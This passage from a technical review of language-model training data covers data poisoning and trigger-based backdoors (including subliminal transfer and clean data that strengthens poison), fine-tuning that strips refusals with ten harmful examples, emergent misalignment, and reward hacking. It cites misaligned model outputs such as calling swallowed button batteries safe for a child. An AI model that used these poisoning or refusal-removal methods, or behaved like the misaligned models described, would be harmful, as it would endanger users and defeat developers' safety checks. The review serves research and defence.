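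Bae and colleagues compared the estimated changes in test loss with the actual ones for networks trained on handwritten digits. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
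| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the smaller correlations are uncertain, but none of those in the first column is distinguishable from zero.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate rather than fragile, but that they estimate the PBRF, not the effect of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this view when scaling the method to large models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it. The defence is sound for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, where a person inspects the results. It doesn't help with removal counts, which depend on what happens after retraining, so a ranking that matches the PBRF perfectly can still be useless for choosing what to delete.

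### Differentiating through training

A newer approach computes the influence of each example on the training run that actually took place. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give example $i$ a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and treat the whole training run as a function $f(w)$ from the weights to some measurement of the final model. Every training step is a formula, so the chain rule can carry the derivative backwards from the last step to the first, adding up each example's contribution along the way. The result is the *metagradient*. The predicted measurement after deleting a set $S$ is then

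$$f(\mathbf{1})-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

This needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached an optimum.

Suppose we estimate the mean of the thousand votes in a single pass, moving the estimate 1% of the way towards each vote in turn. Every later step shrinks an earlier vote's effect by 1%, so the last vote affects the result more than 20,000 times as much as the first. The metagradient reflects this difference, but the classical formula gives every positive vote the same influence because the order of the votes doesn't affect the minimum of the loss.

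Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random seed and data order, and compared the resulting test losses with their predictions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they deleted more of the data, up to 20%.

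Each measurement needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Tracing thousands of separate predictions therefore takes a lot of compute, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops a way to handle many at once. A single behaviour takes less, because the average log-probability of 300 refusals is one number and needs only one metagradient.

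A method whose predictions correlate highly with the actual effects of random subsets may still fail to find the smallest set that reverses a behaviour. In a random subset, the positive and negative effects largely cancel, so the total change is small and a linear prediction works well. A search for the smallest set picks examples that all push the same way, so the model changes much more and the linear prediction becomes less accurate.

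The method also works poorly on long training runs. Lee and colleagues applied it to a model with 86 million parameters that they trained from scratch for 30,518 steps. The metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over the full run, that compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵², far more than standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their rank correlation with retraining was only about 0.2.

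The method worked well over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, scores for four separate stretches of 100 steps had median correlations of at least 0.86, and three of the four reached 0.99. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when the stretch grew to 400 steps, though the longer stretches also used smaller batches. Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning runs lasted 500 steps, so it is unclear whether exact scores would have been reliable there. Ilyas and Engstrom succeeded on complete fine-tuning runs, and they note that the method is better behaved when training starts from a partly trained model.

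Even accurate scores may apply to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same texts barely correlated with the old one (at most 0.09). The kinds of text that had large effects stayed the same. This may explain why Luo and colleagues usually beat random selection by a wide margin when they used a ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose examples for the other three models. The kinds of example that matter seem to carry over between models much better than the effects of individual examples.

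### Small edits to existing examples

Luo and colleagues replaced whole responses, which anyone reading the data could notice. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, asked whether much smaller edits could also change a model's behaviour. For an edit $\delta$ to example $z$, the influence function predicts a parameter change of

$$\Delta\hat\theta\approx-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\big[\nabla_z\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\delta.$$

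The term in brackets describes how the example's gradient changes when its content is edited. Multiplying the whole expression by the gradient of the target behaviour shows which edits would push the model furthest towards that behaviour. Rosser and colleagues use this to adjust the 100 most influential examples step by step, then retrain on the edited data.

The idea goes back to Koh and Liang, who flipped 77% of a dog-versus-fish classifier's test predictions by editing two training images per prediction. They retrained only the last layer, which keeps the problem convex. Rosser and colleagues retrained a whole network on CIFAR-10. For each of 200 test images, they tried to make the network predict each of the ten classes in turn, editing 100 of the 45,000 training images each time. The edits were too faint to see, and the training labels stayed the same.

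The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average. The network already predicted the target class in 200 trials, and the edits made it do so in 547 of the other 1,800 (30%). Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Replacing the 100 images with mislabelled copies of the test image worked better, but anyone looking through the data could spot the copies.

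These trials don't show how many examples must be altered to change a model's behaviour, because Rosser and colleagues repeated only the last of ten training epochs. The effect shrank as they repeated more of the training, and was weakest when they trained from scratch. Edits computed for one network design had only weak and inconsistent effects on another.

The results on language models were much weaker. In one test, a small transformer had learned to encrypt text by shifting each letter a given number of places. Editing 100 of its 30,000 training examples made a chosen wrong shift more likely, but the model still gave the right one a high probability. Even this required changing the numbers that represent each character inside the model, which an attacker who can only edit text couldn't do.

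The most realistic test used a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Rosser and colleagues tried to make it write one animal's name in place of another's, such as "cat" for "bee". They changed about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories, roughly a tenth of the text, and repeated the final 1,000 training steps. The target animal's probability usually rose somewhat, and by more than other animals' did, but it exceeded the original animal's at only about 0.1% of the positions tested.

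Some of the edits were the opposite of what a person would try. To promote "cat" over "bee", the method deleted "cat" from one story and inserted "bee" and "hive". A filter for text that demonstrates the unwanted behaviour would miss such an edit. For now this concern is mostly theoretical, because Rosser and colleagues found no good evidence that their edits would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

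## Safety behaviour changed by small fine-tuning sets

Luo and colleagues changed examples inside a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Many users do something simpler and train a finished chatbot a little further on their own data. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, and some developers sell it as a service for models whose weights they keep private. This extra training leaves out the original training data, including all the refusals, so that data can't counteract the new examples.

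### Ten harmful examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how few fine-tuning examples it takes to weaken a model's safety behaviour. They fine-tuned two leading chatbots of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5, the most harmful.

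| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to reverse GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, if reversal means that more than half of the replies are harmful, and fewer examples might have been enough. Exactly half of Llama-2's replies were harmful after ten examples, and well over half were after fifty. Ten examples with no harmful content, written to make the model more obedient, had almost the same effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them.

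Fine-tuning on ordinary data that nobody had chosen to weaken refusals also made both models give harmful answers more often. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively.

Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data limited the harm. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 91.8%. Adding 10 refusals lowered it to 72.1%, 50 lowered it to 26.4% and 100 lowered it to 23.0%. With Alpaca, 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 did not lower it further. None of these mixtures returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning.

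More recent work suggests that newer models are still easy to change. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that overfitting on as few as ten harmless examples can undo a model's refusals. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt had shifted the safety behaviour of 15 language models.

### Adding data last

These numbers are not comparable with the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in pretraining, which were a tiny part of the corpus. The ten examples in the 2023 study were the entire fine-tuning set, and the model trained on them five times, after all its other training.

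The thousand votes show how much this can matter. If we add negative votes to the original thousand and take the mean again, it takes 61 of them to turn 0.06 negative. Suppose instead that we keep only the mean, and each new vote moves it 1% of the way towards that vote. After $k$ negative votes it stands at

$$1.06\times 0.99^{k}-1,$$

which drops below zero at the sixth vote. It would still take six if the original mean had come from a million votes, because each update uses only the current value.

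Fine-tuning a finished model resembles the second procedure because it starts from the current parameters and never returns to the examples that produced them. The number of refusals in the original data therefore affects the result only through those parameters. However, Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples worked better at the start of fine-tuning, so later examples do not always have more effect.

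To test the risk from bad examples hidden in a training set, a developer needs to insert some and retrain the model, whereas testing what customers could do with the finished model requires training it further. Either experiment could take many more examples than the other to change the model's behaviour.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

The fine-tuning sets described so far taught models to comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a stranger effect, *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones.

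Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

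Training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment. Training on the same insecure code did not cause it either when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, at least on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the answers matters more than their content. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The number of examples needed to undo refusals therefore does not indicate how many are needed to cause emergent misalignment.

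Fine-tuning on data other than code can also make a model misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what share of the fine-tuning data has to be bad to cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong health advice. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% (4,500 examples) and was still mild.

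Wang and colleagues warn that these fractions are not lower bounds. They also kept the total at 6,000 examples throughout, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share.

The effect of insecure code also depends on the data it is mixed with. Wang and colleagues mixed it with secure code, while *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary helpful chats. The GPT-4o models trained on the mixture with chats gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code, but they gave such answers far more often when prompts resembled the code.

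### About 140 good examples

Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with much less data than they had used to produce it. They took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (about 140 examples), the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The study gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

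Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well as retraining on secure code, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps. But this model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misbehaviour more than the insecure coding behind it. On a wider set of tests, rates of some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

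Installing misalignment may take fewer than the 6,000 examples used, so that number can't be compared directly with the 140 used to remove it. The 6,000 is the size of the data set, and Wang and colleagues did not search for the smallest set that would work. When Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during training, the effects of secure and insecure code began to diverge after only about 40 steps.

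Both directions may need little data because the model has already learned both kinds of behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features. One feature responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in pretraining text. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o produce misaligned responses, and weakening it reduced such responses in the fine-tuned models.

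On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a character that the model learned from its pretraining text, and the model takes on the character's other habits too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

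This does not explain why a model would learn to be generally bad instead of only writing bad code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad change is easier for training to reach than the narrow one. The toxic feature was also already noticeably more active when 5% of the data (300 examples) was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Testing only the model's answers would therefore have missed this early effect.

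### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose a different explanation for the loss of refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which makes it easy to undo.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but this fell to 2.1% when researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by teaching only the opening.

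To check whether it does, they measured how far the trained model's predictions differ from the base model's at each position in a harmful answer. At position $k$, given the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, the difference is

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. This is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a reply already contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models also went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

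Fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens a model's refusals partly by changing the first tokens of its responses. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens had the largest gradients and their probabilities changed most. The rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first tokens made the refusals last longer. This is better evidence than the measurements alone because it shows that changes to the early tokens contribute to the loss of refusals.

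Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why training would concentrate on the opening of a refusal. If a model gives the correct next token probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and the gradient with respect to the network's output scores has size between $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$. An unexpected opening token with $p=0.01$ therefore has a gradient of at least 0.99, while a later token with $p=0.99$ has a gradient of at most 0.014, about 70 times smaller. Once the opening makes the rest of a refusal predictable, the later tokens contribute little to training.

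Their theorem assumes that the base model is nearly certain of every later token. In the two Llama models they measured, the average probability was only around 0.5, so the gradient is still at least half the maximum possible for $1-p$. Lyu and colleagues reply that many wordings can express the same refusal. The remaining uncertainty may therefore be about wording, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

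Other results show that safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a staged version. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe responses. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a conversation before replying. Its training had the largest effect around the decision that ends the assessment, not at the first tokens.

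*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a harmful response becomes easier to recognise from a model's activations as it gets longer, if one reads the activations at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model therefore still has information that could support a refusal well after the opening, even while it continues to comply. Lyu and colleagues likewise argue that depth is not the whole explanation, because a model tends to continue whatever it has begun at any point in a response.

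Some researchers have found that refusal is also concentrated in small parts of the network. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) traced over 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of the neurons. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such findings apply to the models tested and do not show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

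The proposal also can't account for emergent misalignment, which occurs even in models that have no layer of safety training to remove. Wang and colleagues produced it just as readily in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues produced it in a base model.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Data added earlier in training can have a more lasting effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of added synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

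The test set had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The documents had been written around 2,671 of these questions, and the other 1,503 were kept separate. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
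| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop on the other questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers. Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI. Luo and colleagues similarly found that rewriting responses often worked better than deleting them.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models the same SFT and DPO, using data from Olmo 3. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After more than two million training conversations, the gap had narrowed only from 36 percentage points to 25.

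The added text came to about 5.5 billion tokens, far more than the fine-tuning sets above, with an average of 2,815 documents for each of the 2,671 questions. Adding only 500 million tokens of the documents in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining had a similar effect. The rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents ran through the whole of pretraining.

These results don't show that the model would withstand ten harmful examples. Its good behaviour persisted through some further harmless training, but Tice and colleagues found that the documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment. In the test, the model only chooses between two written options, which is easier than behaving well in a long task. They also did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, because pretraining was too expensive.

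### Why testing can't certify the next update

Bakman and colleagues prove that *black-box* tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, cannot establish whether a finished model will stay safe after more training, however many questions they include. A model may avoid every answer on a forbidden list and still give one of them after a single gradient step, even on harmless data.

This is because two sets of parameters can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, a model with two parameters and the output $abx$ will output $x$ both when $a=b=1$ and when $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. Suppose we train each version for one step of size 0.01 on an example with input 1 and target 1.2, using half the squared error as the loss.

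| Parameters before | Output before | Parameters after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 1 | $a=1.002$, $b=1.002$ | 1.004 |
| $a=10$, $b=0.1$ | 1 | $a=10.0002$, $b=0.12$ | 1.200 |

No question about the original outputs could have distinguished the two versions, yet the same step moved the second one 50 times as far.

In a larger network, the step can also affect different inputs. Let $h(x)$ be the values in the last hidden layer and $W$ the output weights, so the output is $Wh(x)$. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace $h(x)$ with $Ah(x)$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, and every output stays the same. If a step of size $\alpha$ on input $x$ updates only the output weights, and the output error there is $e$, the output for another input $x'$ changes by

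$$-\alpha\,e\,h(x)^{\top}A^{\top}A\,h(x').$$

The product after $e$ acts as the similarity between the two inputs, like the kernel in the earlier model. Changing $A$ changes this similarity without changing any current output. A mathematics problem and a dangerous request could therefore be unrelated in one version of the network and closely linked in another. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden answers concealed this way can grow in proportion to the network's number of hidden parameters.

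The theorem shows that such fragile models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Bakman and colleagues trained models for one step on each of four harmless datasets and measured how often they replied safely to the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. The ordinary Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 97.5% before the training step and at least 97.3% after it. Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 85.2% to between 78.6% and 85.1%, depending on the dataset. A version of the Llama model deliberately made fragile fell from 95.4% to 8.5%.

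They leave open whether anything so extreme arises naturally. They also define a robust model very strictly, as one that stays safe after a step of any size, and a large enough step can break an ordinary network. But the two-parameter example uses a small, fixed step, so black-box tests would be insufficient even under a looser definition.

Models with similar safety test results can respond differently to fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 both gave harmful replies less than 2% of the time before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on ten examples raised the rate to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama-2. The training settings were not identical, so differences between the models may not explain the whole gap. A safety certificate that covers later fine-tuning would require information about the model's parameters and the update procedure. Without such a certificate, a developer has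 to repeat the safety tests after every update.

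## Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

In the poisoning experiments so far, adding clean data either weakened the poison or made little difference. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported a case where clean data made the poison work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 poisoned examples, and the planted behaviour never appeared. When they added 100,000 clean examples to the same 5,000, it appeared in 72% of replies to prompts containing the trigger. They call this *homeopathic learning*, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

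### A trait carried by lists of numbers

Their main experiment uses *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. In the original demonstration, by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student", the same model without the instructions, trained on those numbers and came to prefer owls too.

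Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instructions shift the teacher's activations in a fixed direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift, which brings out the trait in ordinary conversation. Adding this direction to an untrained model's activations largely reproduced the trait, and removing it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers almost stopped the transfer. The direction affects numbers differently in different models, so the data seldom affects a student that is a different kind of model.

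Subliminal data can also carry a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on number sequences, without seeing any names or French. It then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names.

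Clarke and colleagues put the trigger in the training prompts. Their teacher model, Qwen3-8B instructed to reply only in German, wrote number lists for a user called Michael. The same model without the instructions wrote the clean lists, for users with other names or none. A filter kept only correctly formatted lists of integers. The researchers then gave each student model everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael.

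The student trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test.

As the share of poisoned data grew, its effect rose and then fell. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate of German replies to Michael was 0% with no poisoned lists, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and 0% again when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the rate was 36.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned, so the rise and fall is better established than the height or position of the peak.

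### Training length, trigger and number of poisoned examples

Adding clean data also lengthens training, but this does not explain the result, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Using more poisoned data did not reproduce the result either. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, German never exceeded 4% of replies to Michael, and it was about as common for names that were not in the training data.

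Repetition was not necessary either. A student trained once on each of 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists answered Michael in German 84% of the time.

The effect required the trigger names. When Clarke and colleagues removed them from all prompts in nine versions of the experiment, including some that had produced German more than 90% of the time, the rate of German fell to 0% in every version.

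Clean data could not make up for too few poisoned examples. The next table shows how often Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German after training on different numbers of poisoned lists, always with 100,000 clean ones.

| Poisoned lists | German replies to Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

The minimum is approximate, because other runs with 500 poisoned lists peaked anywhere from 0% to 30%. It also depended on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, no run with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples produced any German, while all three runs with batches of 256 produced some. German started to appear at about one poisoned list per batch.

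This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis of Souly and colleagues that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Under that hypothesis, the small batches should have done better, since roughly 4,800 steps included a poisoned list at a batch size of 16, compared with 2,800 at 256. But the two studies planted very different behaviours, and neither explains how batch size matters.

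Too much clean data can also weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, two runs peaked at 10% and 24%, but with 200,000 clean lists they peaked at 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the effect did not weaken, even with 400,000 clean ones.

### Which clean data works

The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, the student never answered in German. Replacing half of them lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the Alpaca answers. Unrelated data therefore doesn't reliably prevent the backdoor if some matching clean data remains.

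The clean lists did not have to come from the original model, at least for Gemma. With random integers in the same format, Gemma replied in German 38% to 46% of the time, compared with 88% to 98% with lists that the original model wrote. Random integers had no consistent effect on Qwen3-8B.

The training method also mattered. Clarke and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to that technique, but when Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, all nine runs learned to answer Michael in German. Six later lost the behaviour completely, so it seems that LoRA helps the behaviour last but isn't needed to produce it. Plain stochastic gradient descent never produced any German. Blank and colleagues also found that subliminal learning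 needs an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps separately, because otherwise a few very large gradients drown out the signal.

### Bird names, cheating and digits

The other experiments suggest that homeopathic learning is not limited to subliminal learning. In one, each poisoned example paired a request for a bird species with a name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that is no longer in use. Earlier research had found that training on such answers could make GPT-4.1 talk like someone from the 19th century about unrelated subjects, but had hardly any effect on smaller models.

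Clarke and colleagues used 600 of these examples with the name Michael. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of Michael's general questions. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which James or Alice asked and the answer was a bird name still in use, raised the rate to 71.9%. Both rates are overestimates, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A researcher checked 220 of the answers the judge had accepted from Gemma and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the rest contained only archaic fragments, but these fragments also appeared only for Michael, so the link to the trigger is real.

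The closest clean examples had the largest effect here too. In a smaller training set, clean answers that gave the modern names of the same birds led to a rate of 60.1% in Qwen3-8B, while names of other birds led to about 40%. General instructions had no effect.

The most worrying version involved *inoculation prompting*, a safety technique. A developer who has to train on examples of bad behaviour explicitly asks for that behaviour in the prompt, hoping that the model won't behave badly when nobody asks. The bad behaviour here was reward hacking, or gaming the way a task is scored. In one example, a user asks for a definition and says it will be scored by its share of technical terms, and the answer is just a string of keywords. The inoculation prompt described passing the grading script as the model's only goal. Clean examples paired similar tasks with an ordinary prompt and Qwen3-8B's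 own answers.

Every training set had 970 examples, so all runs took the same number of steps. With all 970 poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. With only 194 poisoned and the rest clean, the rate was 15.7%. In one answer, the model assured a user that button batteries are safe for a child to swallow. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

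Clarke and colleagues reported each run at its worst epoch, which inflates the rates slightly. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% when measured this way, so choosing the worst epoch accounts for about one percentage point of the rise.

The last experiment used a small image classifier and trained all its weights. The poisoned examples were 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also had 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained classifier labelled 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. The clean 0s to 4s strengthened the backdoor even though the number of training steps was fixed, so the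 classifier trained on each poisoned image only 8 times, compared with about 38 times without them.

The classifier almost always labelled patched digits from 0 to 4, the kind poisoned in its training data, as 7, whether or not it was also trained on clean data. Without clean data, it also labelled 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned to label these digits as 7 even without the patch, and the clean examples taught it to rely on the patch.

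### A regression with two weights

A ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, can reproduce this change of explanation. Suppose each of $m$ poisoned examples contains both the task, such as writing a number list, and the trigger, and shows one unit of the trait. Each of $c$ clean examples contains the task alone and shows none. With a weight $a$ on the task and $b$ on the trigger, the model predicts $a+b$ for poisoned examples and $a$ for clean ones, and training minimises

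$$m(1-a-b)^2+c\,a^2+\lambda(a^2+b^2).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $(c+\lambda)a=m(1-a-b)$, and doing the same for $b$ gives $\lambda b=m(1-a-b)$. Hence $a=\lambda b/(c+\lambda)$, and substituting this into the second equation gives

$$b=\frac{1}{1+\lambda/m+\lambda/(c+\lambda)}.$$

With 100 poisoned examples and $\lambda=10$, the weights are:

| Clean examples $c$ | Task weight $a$ | Trigger weight $b$ |
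|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 90 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 9,990 | 0.001 | 0.91 |

Without clean data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data provide no basis for separating their effects. The penalty then favours an even split, because two equal weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight with the same total. Each clean example increases the error from a given task weight, so the trigger has to account for more of the trait. The trigger weight can't exceed $1/(1+\lambda/m)$, however much clean data there is. With a single poisoned example, that limit is 0.09. In this model, the limit plays the role of a minimum number of poisoned examples.

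In this example clean data can't even double the trigger weight, whereas the real students went from no German to a lot of it. The model that Clarke and colleagues propose allows a much larger rise. They assume that a network represents the task far more strongly than a name in the prompt. A strongly represented feature needs only a small weight to change the output, so the penalty on using it is lighter. If $a$ and $b$ now stand for how much the task and the trigger contribute to the output, each has its own penalty, with $\lambda_a$ much smaller than $\lambda_b$. They also add a number $q$ between 0 and 1 for how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The result is

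$$b=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_b/m+\lambda_b/(\lambda_a+qc)}.$$

For illustration, they set $\lambda_a=50$ and $\lambda_b=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples, $b$ is 0.03 if there is no clean data or if the clean data is unrelated ($q=0$), and 0.76 with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples. They also assume that ordinary questions contain the trigger but not the task, so whatever the model has attributed to the task doesn't appear in its answers.

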